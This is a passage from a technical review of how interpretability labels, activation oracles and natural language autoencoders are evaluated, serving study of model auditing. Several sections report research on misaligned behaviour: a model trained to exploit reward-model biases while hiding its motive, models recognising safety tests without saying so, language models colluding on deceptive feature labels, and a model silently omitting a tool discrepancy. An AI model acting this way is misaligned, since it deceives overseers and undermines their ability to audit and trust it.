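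Random damage is artificial, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they replaced the right concept with a real broader category. They present the checks as necessary but not sufficient. Balanced accuracy is still useful for comparing labels on near misses, since it fell by 0.30 in the grief example, but it shouldn't be taken as a label's accuracy on ordinary text.

Oikarinen and colleagues also warn against relying on passages written to fit the label, which the agents in the last section use. If a neuron is active on all pets but is labelled "dogs", every new passage about dogs will activate it. The test will reveal the mistake only if the passages that should be inactive happen to include one about another pet, such as a cat.

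### High scores without reading the label

Chen found that the way some tests are built reveals the answers. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing results for an SAE on GPT-2 small, active passages are 17 tokens long, and 91.3% of them have the feature's highest activation on the middle token. The markers therefore nearly always include the middle token in active passages, but almost never in inactive ones.

Chen tried a rule that ignores the label and the text and answers "yes" whenever the middle token has a marker. Its balanced accuracy was 0.979 on 1,001 stored runs for 500 random features, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. A rule that only counted markers scored 0.969, because inactive passages had more markers.

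Neuronpedia doesn't store the positions of the markers, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. If the markers in the inactive passages were actually placed at random, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, and its lead would no longer be statistically clear. The counting rule doesn't depend on those positions. EleutherAI's current code always marks the same position in inactive passages, which is a different giveaway. A rule based on that position scored 0.978.

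Simulation has a similar weakness when the test mixes top passages with random ones. Suppose the activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0 in one passage and all zero in another. A scorer that predicts 1 for every token in the first passage and 0 for every token in the second gets a correlation of 0.38 without identifying the active token. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top passages first. Predicting activity on those five would score 0.227 on average, higher than GPT-4's 0.160, although GPT-4 had no access to the order.

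The finding doesn't show that the language models used these shortcuts. Of the 11 active passages whose middle token had no marker, each of the three models Chen examined still accepted 9 or 10. The models also rejected all five inactive passages whose middle token had a marker. But these are very few cases, and Chen could not rule out that the models used the number of markers.

Chen also tested whether the shortcut changes which features score best. Jev's simulation scores for 49 features on Neuronpedia's passages had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on ordinary text. The test did not show that the shortcut had changed the ranking. The average score fell from 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages to 0.331 on ordinary text, but the ordinary passages were also longer and included more random text, so the shortcut may not explain the whole drop.

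The danger is greater for a scorer trained on such data. A small model that Chen trained on Neuronpedia's passages scored 0.526 on new features, compared with 0.438 for the same model trained without labels. On ordinary text, the model trained with labels scored only 0.193.

Some repairs are simple. Chen cut passages from ordinary text so that the highest activation could fall anywhere, and the best rule based on position then scored 0.015. For fuzzing, Chen proposes placing the markers in inactive passages in the same pattern as in active ones, but has not built such a test. Chen also recommends reporting every score alongside that of the best rule that ignores the label.

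### High scores in untrained models

A label can also pass a fair test without showing that the model has learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label and score 100 features from each SAE.

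In many settings, the fuzzing scores were similar for the trained and random models. At 6.9 billion parameters, their curves overlapped. As a control, the team fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent representation. Scores then fell to near chance.

The control suggests an explanation. Even a random network starts with the same vector each time it reads a given word, and enough of that vector remains for an SAE to find it. One feature in an untrained model was active on the word "papers", and its label described that word. The scorer was right to accept the label, but the feature reflects the input rather than anything the model learned.

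Heap and colleagues could tell trained models from random ones with a simple additional measure of how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, while in random ones most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. The label scores also separated trained from random models better when the models were small. The team claims only that a high average score is not enough to show that SAEs find something in trained models, not that they find nothing.

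### Separating explainer failures from SAE failures

When a score is low, a researcher needs to know whether to rewrite the label or retrain the SAE. In *DECODE* (November 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues described a tool for telling which is needed. They tried it on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had labels from three explainers, and each label had fuzzing, detection and embedding scores.

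Three interpretability researchers used the tool to sort features into five categories. One was for well-explained features. Two were for explainer failures, in which the label misses a pattern of spelling or of context, and two were for SAE failures, in which a feature has no coherent pattern or arbitrarily splits a concept with another feature. Each researcher sorted about 100 features by hand in roughly two hours, and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest.

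All three concluded that most failures came from the SAE. They counted 45 to 51% of features as well explained and 43 to 46% as having no coherent pattern, which rewriting the labels would not fix.

Kim and colleagues then replaced the researchers with fixed thresholds, mostly on the scores. In a reference set of 233 features, this rule classified 58% of the incoherent features as well-explained and only 10% as incoherent, while the researchers correctly classified 67 to 87% of them. The rule did better on well-explained features, correctly classifying 84% of them, compared with 55 to 75% for the researchers.

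The comparison is somewhat unfair to the scores, because the rule's default threshold was an average score of 0.35, below the 0.5 that the team gives as the chance level. A stricter rule might have caught more of the incoherent features. The reference set is also not independent, since one author made the final decisions after consulting Claude Opus 4.8. Measured against that set, the classifier's extended decisions were poor, with F1 scores of 0.23 to 0.29 averaged over the five categories, compared with 0.60 to 0.65 for the researchers' own decisions. The percentages for the whole SAE are therefore rough.

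The individual cases are more convincing. One feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had a feature of its own. Both labels were accurate, and the arbitrary split became obvious only when a researcher compared the two features. This closely resembles the absorption described earlier.

Heap and colleagues give a clear example of an explainer failing. A feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but the explainer missed the shared word and wrote a label about people or entities with authority over something.

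### How well model judges agree with people

EleutherAI asked people to rate how well labels fitted the marked tokens in 700 passages, covering 81 features. It then calculated the rank correlation between their average rating for each feature and each automated score. A rank correlation of 1 means that both put the features in the same order. Fuzzing agreed best with people, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60, detection at 0.59 and embedding similarity at 0.32.

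Agreement is higher when people and models do the same task. On intruder detection, Paulo and Belrose report a rank correlation of 0.85 between human accuracy and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a smaller set of 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87, and Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one person's and 0.69 with the other's. But each feature in that set had only three to five questions, and the two people were the paper's authors.

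The results depend on the choice of judge. Llama 3.1 8B found the intruder only 27% of the time, barely better than guessing, and its results had a correlation of 0.64 with people's. The larger models mostly rated features as less interpretable than people did, so they don't seem to have relied on patterns that people can't see.

These models also agreed with one another more than with people. For example, Claude's correlation with QwQ 32B was 0.91, while their correlations with people were 0.84 and 0.78. Shared habits could explain this, but so could noise in the human scores, since people answered 10 to 20 questions per feature and the models answered 100.

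Human judgement is also an imperfect standard. The three researchers who used DECODE reached only moderate to substantial agreement (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.48 to 0.66). They differed mainly in how strictly they separated well-explained features from incoherent ones.

### Shared blind spots

Often the same model, or a closely related one, both writes and scores the labels. In the DECODE study, Llama 3.1 70B wrote one of each feature's three labels and scored all of them. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop. They argue that the risk of favouritism is limited because the scorer has to classify passages instead of rating the label's quality. This answers one worry well, because the real activations determine whether a classification is correct, regardless of any bias the scorer has towards the label.

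Scoring doesn't catch errors that the explainer and scorer share. A phrase might mean something more specific to both models than it does to a human reader, so a label could score well and still mislead people. OpenAI worried about this in 2023 and checked that people also preferred the higher-scoring labels.

A more ordinary problem is that both models miss the same condition. In the last section, an agent found that a feature labelled as being about technology and troubleshooting also required informal French. Suppose the active test passages are all in informal French, and the inactive ones are random text on other subjects. A scorer using the incomplete label would classify all of them correctly, even if the scorer were a person or a model from another company. Only a troubleshooting passage in English or formal French would expose the error.

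Using the same passages to write and test a label has a similar effect. Chen found that EleutherAI's code selects the passages for both steps with the same random seed, so 10 of the 50 active test passages for each feature had already appeared in the explainer's prompt.

Agreement between several explainers is weaker evidence than it seems if they all read similar passages. It can also influence the people who check the labels. One researcher in the DECODE study read what the explainers agreed on before reading the passages, and later reversed three decisions. The two who read the passages first did not have this problem.

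Shared errors could also be deliberate. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models coordinated to give features deceptive labels. If a model under study might have an incentive to deceive, a related model should not be the only one scoring the labels for its features.

### A minimum test set

A label that a researcher plans to rely on should pass at least the following tests. The numbers are rough guides.

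1. **New active passages.** Use at least 50 that the explainer never received, from the whole range of activation strengths, with the highest activation in varying positions.
2. **Near misses.** Use at least 50 inactive passages that fit most of the label, such as anger for a grief feature. Include some that activate the most similar features in the dictionary.
3. **Random passages.** For a feature active in 0.1% of text, use about 3,000. If the scorer wrongly accepts none of them, the error rate is probably below 0.1%, and precision is above 50% if recall is near perfect. At the prices in the cost table, detection on this many passages with Llama 3.1 70B costs about 18 cents per feature. Report precision and recall separately.
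4. **Baselines.** On the same passages, score a label taken from another feature and the best rule that ignores the label. The real label should clearly beat both.
5. **Other judges.** Repeat the test with a scorer from a different model family. A person should read a sample of the passages before seeing the label, then go through the scorer's errors.
6. **Effects on the output.** If the label will be used to steer the model or explain its behaviour, amplify and ablate the feature, and repeat this on reworded prompts. In Munigety's study, the name features' effects weakened substantially under such changes even when the features were still active.
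7. **An untrained model.** To claim that the features reflect something the model learned, run the whole pipeline on a copy with random weights and compare the results.

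## Training a model to describe another model's activations

The last two sections covered labels for parts of a model, and each label stays the same on every input. If 60 features are active on a token, a reader gets 60 short labels and has to work out what they mean together. More recently, researchers have trained language models, called activation verbalizers, to take the whole activation vector from one token and describe it in words. These descriptions can be more specific than labels because each applies to a single token in a single text. They are also harder to test, because detection and simulation check a label against many passages, and a description of one activation can't be used to predict activations on other passages.

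### Labels from directions alone

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models to label an SAE feature from its decoder direction. They added the direction to the model's residual stream while it read a fixed prompt, and trained the later layers to write the feature's Neuronpedia label. They trained on 12,000 to 48,000 features per SAE, after using a language model to filter out unreliable labels. The trained model needs only one short prompt to label a new feature, so nobody has to search a large body of text for example passages.

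The best version, with 27 billion parameters and features from layer 16, matched Neuronpedia's label for 52 to 56% of features on two broad test sets. It matched 80.5% on low-numbered features, which the SAE's training prioritizes. With features from layer 53, the match rate on the broad sets fell to about 25%, and the smallest model never reached 20%.

A label from the verbalizer can agree with Neuronpedia's and still be wrong, because Neuronpedia's labels come from top examples and share their faults. The verbalizer was trained on those labels, so it probably learned some of the same faults, although Meng and colleagues argue that reading the direction itself avoids the superficial labels that examples produce. The verbalizer does respond to the geometry, since adding two directions at once produced a label that combined their meanings, and reversing a direction shifted the meaning.

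### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about another model's activations, such as "What is the secret word?" The design comes from LatentQA, a 2024 method that trained a model on activations paired with written answers. Researchers can be sure of an answer if they supplied the information themselves. For example, if the system prompt tells the subject model to talk like a pirate, they know the answer to a question about its style. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) describes the usual training set as about a million examples, including questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the tokens around a saved activation.

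The oracle is usually a copy of the subject model with a small trained addition to its weights. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the subject model's activation h changes the oracle's own activation r at a placeholder:

r_new = r + ‖r‖ × h/‖h‖

If r is (3, 4), which has length 5, and h is (0, 20), then h is rescaled to (0, 5) and the oracle continues from (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). Only the direction of h matters, so (0, 2) would have the same effect.

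Torrielli and colleagues tested four oracles on models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without writing it. Across 6,000 free-text samples per oracle, the oracles named the word 22 to 43% of the time. Accuracy rose to 53–65% when the oracles instead scored each of the 20 possible words. No method could have exceeded 5% without the activations. Most wrong answers in free text were generic words such as "secret" or "password", which took probability away from the right word.

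An auditor also needs to know which answers to trust. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A confidence measure unrelated to correctness would score 0.5.

| Source of the confidence | Range over four oracles |
|---|---|
| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 0.40 to 0.53 |
| Probability of "very high" among five fixed labels | 0.64 to 0.81 |
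| Probability of the answer word | 0.67 to 0.91 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.72 to 0.89 |
| Scores for the 20 listed words | 0.92 to 0.96 |

One oracle wrote "100" almost every time. Scoring a list works best, but an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list. Without one, the most reliable guide is agreement among repeated answers. Tuning this measure on five secret words with known answers is enough to make it roughly a probability.

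Training an oracle on a suspicious model's own activations can also make it worse at reading that model. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found this in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, using five secret words. For subject models that were trained only on the word game and gave helpful clues, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for oracles trained on a model with the same secret. A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle, so the information had reached the oracle without appearing in its answer.

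A plausible explanation is that a trace present in every training example doesn't help the oracle tell one answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it. The differences were smaller for subject models that refused to discuss the secret, and all the oracles read these models poorly. Whatever the explanation, an auditor should include an oracle trained on the model from before the suspicious fine-tuning.

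### A round trip through text

Oracles need training questions with known answers. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic published in May 2026, do not. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the subject model together:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt in which a rescaled activation h takes the place of one token's embedding. It writes four or five short snippets describing the activation.
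2. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only this description. A learned linear map with a constant added turns its activation at the last token into an estimate ĥ of the original.

The training loss is the average squared error, and the team reports it as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

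Here h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each is at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.95, 0.31) for the first and (0.44, 0.90) for the second, the squared errors are about 0.10 and 0.20. The average is 0.15, so the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.70.

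The team has to begin with a warm start, because a plain copy of the model has never received a middle-layer activation as an embedding and writes nonsense about it. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text cut off at random points and lists what a language model would probably be using to predict the next token. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

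Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbalizer writes descriptions and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is lower. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. For Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or true. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose. The final method therefore also penalises the verbalizer for writing very differently from how it wrote after the warm start. The team looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text. During training, descriptions also became more useful for predicting known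 facts, although some gains were small. On one set of classification questions, accuracy for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The reconstructor lets researchers test a description by editing it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 tends to end the next line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the model's activation at the line break already mentions a rabbit. In that description, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other and added the difference to that activation.

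When the edit was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". This supports the idea that the model was planning its rhyme, but the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit may simply have made that word more likely.

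A second experiment avoids this problem. A system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description of one token of the system prompt and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. Since the edit inserted no odd number, word promotion does not explain the result well. However, the model's original tendency to give even numbers is fragile and does not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

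### Russian replies to English questions

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions portrayed the user as a Russian speaker long before the reply began, even before the message mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the coming reply and hardly ever any other foreign language.

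This led the team to suspect faulty fine-tuning data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They then found such data. This case study is the most convincing because the descriptions suggested something specific that the team could check without the NLA.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. Attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly features influence one another, supported this. Some descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. Their reading is reasonable, but it shows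 that even a readable description can need a lot of interpretation.

### Unspoken evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves differently. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also represent the suspicion without writing it. To look for such suspicion, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a language model read the NLA's descriptions of the activations at those tokens. They counted a transcript as aware if even one description referred to a test.

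On 10 of 16 evaluations, the model was counted as aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten it never mentioned its suspicion. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, reports 16% for a test of destructive coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The figure was below 1% in ordinary use of Claude.

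Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so the team checked whether the measure changed as expected. Besides comparing tests with real use, they steered the model towards and away from evaluation awareness, and the measure rose and fell accordingly on all six evaluations they sampled. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same every time, though several of the differences were within noise.

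The percentages are useful only for comparison. Each transcript has 50 descriptions and counts as aware if the grader flags any of them, so a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would wrongly count about 5% of transcripts as aware. The measure can also miss awareness, since on the blackmail test it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it suspected a test.

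The descriptions may also be detecting something other than a belief about being tested. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that a state representing artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the three checks in the same way as such a belief. One of the excerpts counted as awareness on SWE-bench reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which supports their point. Steering doesn't settle the question either, because if researchers add a vector for "this is a test" and the verbalizer then mentions a test, this mainly shows that the verbalizer can read the vector. The experiments are good evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use without saying so, but weaker evidence that it suspects a test in the way a person would.

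### An auditing game

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs help an AI agent find a hidden motive in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that described 52 such biases, then trained it to act on 47 of them while hiding the reason. For example, it added chocolate to recipes. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

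Without access to the training data, auditors with NLAs won 12 to 15% of the time. Those without NLAs won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools such as SAEs. The SAEs had features for individual habits, but not for the motive behind them.

NLAs also helped auditors that could search all of the training data, but not those that could search only the pretraining data. The latter often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. NLAs mainly helped auditors connect an odd habit to the common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

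Two aspects of the setup make the result less general. The team read activations from just before the middle of the model because earlier work had found the relevant features there. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through contained no mention of reward models, and a real auditor would not know in advance which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the invented study. That is legitimate in an audit, but when the study appears in a description, we can't tell how much came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's weights.

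### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that reconstruction rewards a description for distinguishing an activation from others, not for correctly saying what the activation does. In their example, a description lists some words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the description instead ended with the claim that the model was guessing the reader's social class, the score would change only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the claim was true.

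The case studies partly answer this objection, because they tested descriptions against the model's behaviour or its training data. Šekrst and Geld accept those tests but note that the evidence then comes from the tests, not the reconstruction score. They add that such tests are hardest to find for hidden goals and deception, where people most want to use the tool. The objection shows that a high FVE is not a reason to believe any particular sentence in an NLA description, though it doesn't show that the descriptions are mostly wrong.

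In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested whether the reconstructor of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B could be used to tell accurate descriptions from false ones. A description scored higher if the reconstructor turned it into a vector closer to the real activation. The right description scored higher than a description of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But it scored higher than a copy of itself with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With 35 conversations, the 60.2% result is compatible with chance.

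The reconstructor's error was more sensitive to a description's wording than to the truth of one claim. In one conversation, changing "trademark" to "copyright" made the description false. Edits like this increased the error, measured as the angle to the true activation, by an average of 0.06 degrees. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees.

The test assumes that the NLA's original description is true, which is a generous assumption. If the original claim was already false, replacing it with another false one should make no consistent difference, and the result would move towards 50%. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones.

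Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, also changed individual claims, in a different test of the released Qwen NLA. Changing a claim made a clear difference to the reconstruction for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The true share is probably higher, because the test also missed most cases of a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected its score, but hiding its content words lowered it drastically. The reconstructor seems to depend much more on the general subject than on particular facts.

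In small artificial models, Dingeto found that the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, in which false wording carried information that only that reconstructor could use. Denamganaï looked for such codes in the released Qwen NLA and found little sign of them. When a model outside the pair paraphrased the verbalizer's text, the reconstruction typically moved only 2.1% of the way toward the reconstruction for a different conversation, although about one paraphrase in 20 changed it much more.

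### Confabulation rates

The false claims are often easy to spot. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was about a person's real name, but gave that name as Kristopher Ellis and then added two more invented names.

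Lek and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into claims and check each against the source text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. The descriptions were still informative enough that a second language model, given only a description and ten candidate continuations of the text, could pick the true one at least 96% of the time.

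The confabulation figures don't measure how often descriptions of the model's processing are wrong. For example, a correct statement that the model plans to write "rabbit" could count as unsupported if the word has not yet appeared in the text. But this does not explain invented names and quotations.

It is less clear whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as their Claude NLAs trained. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs for three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The studies used different models and judges, which may explain the difference. Neither study found that better reconstruction makes descriptions more truthful.

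### What a description adds to the prompt

Many questions that NLAs can answer, such as what a text is about, are easy for anyone who can read the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full input would probably do well on all their tests of informativeness. Denamganaï makes the general point that reading activations as well as the transcript can help only with questions that the transcript doesn't settle.

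Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the four released NLAs to models fine-tuned to hide a word. For the same prompt, they subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the NLA describe the difference. The descriptions named the hidden word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, so the prompt could not have revealed the word.

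This is cleaner evidence than the auditing game because the released NLAs were trained only on the original models, so the secrets could not have come from the NLAs' own weights. But an auditor needs the model from before fine-tuning to use the method. The method was also less effective at detecting broader misalignment, where it did better than a baseline that used only the model's outputs but worse than the best methods for comparing models.

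NLAs were trained only on single activations, so it was unclear whether they could describe a difference between activations. The team first tested this with word analogies, such as adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man". At the most informative token, the NLAs mentioned the word that completes the analogy 80 to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

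### Reading descriptions with care

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had anticipated much of this criticism. They use NLAs to suggest hypotheses and follow four rules when reading the output:

- Give more weight to the general theme than to names, quotations and other details. For a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA correctly identified the subject but named a source that the passage did not mention.
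- Trust a claim more if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. When the team compared the last ten tokens of each text, claims that recurred were more likely to be true.
- Check claims about the input against the input.
- Confirm any claim about the model's reasoning with another method.

The first two rules have been tested only on claims about the text. Neighbouring tokens also have similar activations, so the verbalizer may make the same mistake about all of them. The reconstructor is of limited help in checking a claim. On average, deleting true claims raised its error more than deleting false ones, but the result was too noisy to use for judging a single claim.

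The team's best argument for NLAs over oracles is that an NLA receives no leading question. Asking an oracle whether the user is Russian could itself suggest the answer, whereas an NLA that keeps mentioning Russian does so without being asked about it. When the team turned NLA verbalizers into oracles, simply rewording the questions changed their scores by about 10%. The team also suggests that a verbalizer has less room to draw new conclusions than a model asked about its whole transcript, because the verbalizer receives only one activation. But the team concedes that a verbalizer could still infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

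Compute limits how often researchers can apply these rules. A description takes about 500 tokens to write, so describing every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Proposed repairs

In Flow-NLA, a method by Lek and colleagues, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and has to remove the noise. This addresses a problem with ordinary NLA training, which can fail to reward a true and useful description. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but right and left average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no closer than before. With Flow-NLA, if the noisy copy lies between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to infer that the activation points right, so the description earns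 a reward.

| Claims unsupported or contradicted | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions were about as useful overall as before, and they were more clearly written. But most of their claims still had no support in the text, and Flow-NLA does not directly reward true claims either.

Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the subject model instead of the verbalizer. Small linear predictors added during training keep chosen facts easy to read from the activations. A separate probe can then check a description's claims about those facts. On Pythia-160M, the probe was tested on separating true claims from false ones edited to fool the reconstructor. It scored 0.95 with RECAP and 0.51 without it, where 0.5 is chance. RECAP had only a small effect on the model's predictions. Researchers have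 to choose the facts before training, so RECAP can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to list. Using it on a finished model requires further training.

Denamganaï proposes rewarding descriptions that help distinguish a true claim from a similar false one, but has not yet trained an NLA this way.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a check that works with existing NLAs. The researcher edits a clause about what an activation does and runs the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, as in the rabbit experiment. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the clause stays marked as unverified. If it changes, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes as the clause predicts. Many clauses would probably remain unverified, since single edits barely changed the reconstruction in Denamganaï's and Dingeto's tests.

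## Deciding whether labelled parts are worth using

An accurate label may not be useful. To test whether labelled parts help, researchers choose a task they can describe without mentioning interpretability, such as spotting harmful requests. They then compare the parts with the simplest method that does the same task.

### Detecting a property that already has a name

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. An ordinary probe predicts the answer from the whole activation, while their SAE probe used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" texts.

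The team expected the SAE probe to have an advantage when training data is poor, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features is less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data. It therefore tested four difficult conditions: as few as two training examples, classes as unbalanced as 5% to 95%, up to half of the training answers flipped at random, and test texts that differed from the training texts, for instance in language.

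A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports whichever does best on the test data will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, the team simulated a researcher who picks a method using separate validation data, choosing first from five ordinary kinds of probe and then from the same five plus SAE probes. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered average test performance. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding them did not improve the average. Validation data would have been misleading in the other two conditions, so the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, an ordinary linear classifier, which did better on average in both.

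SAEs looked promising at several points in the project, but the team reports in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that the improvements disappeared each time it tried hard to find a strong baseline.

In another 2025 study, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of the same model. They used about 4,000 prompts for training and 3,850 from other datasets for testing, including jailbreaks absent from the training data. Some test prompts only looked harmful, such as one asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

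Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. About 20 features together could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse on the unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activation, so the reconstruction had lost some of the relevant information.

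### What a failed probe says about the features

Smith and colleagues give two possible explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe does well by combining many other concepts. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE failed to learn it. A later result makes the second explanation more plausible in general. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known features, and SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. The result may differ for real activations, but nobody can check because the true features are unknown.

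Marks, an Anthropic researcher, objected in a discussion of the DeepMind results that this kind of experiment doesn't test whether an SAE has found a model's concepts, because even a perfect list of them might not help a classifier generalise. Another participant explained that this could happen if the model's concept of harm differs slightly from the one the benchmark's authors had in mind. A probe trained on their examples can match their concept, while an SAE should find the model's. The model's concept might be more useful for predicting what the model will do, so a fairer test would be to predict whether it will refuse.

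Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the probing result was one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs. The others were failures on other tasks, known defects such as absorption, and the difficulty of finding any convincing success. Nanda would have accepted results slightly worse than those of ordinary probes, but thought such a large gap meant the SAE had not found the right concepts.

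Both arguments are reasonable and lead to the same advice. Someone who has labelled examples of a property and only needs to detect it should train an ordinary probe. Marks thinks SAE features should be tested differently, by having a person read their labels and decide which ones a classifier may use. In one such experiment, Marks and others removed gender from a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, without any data that separated gender from profession. But deleting gendered words later turned out to work well too, so the task was less impressive than it had seemed.

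### Steering towards a concept

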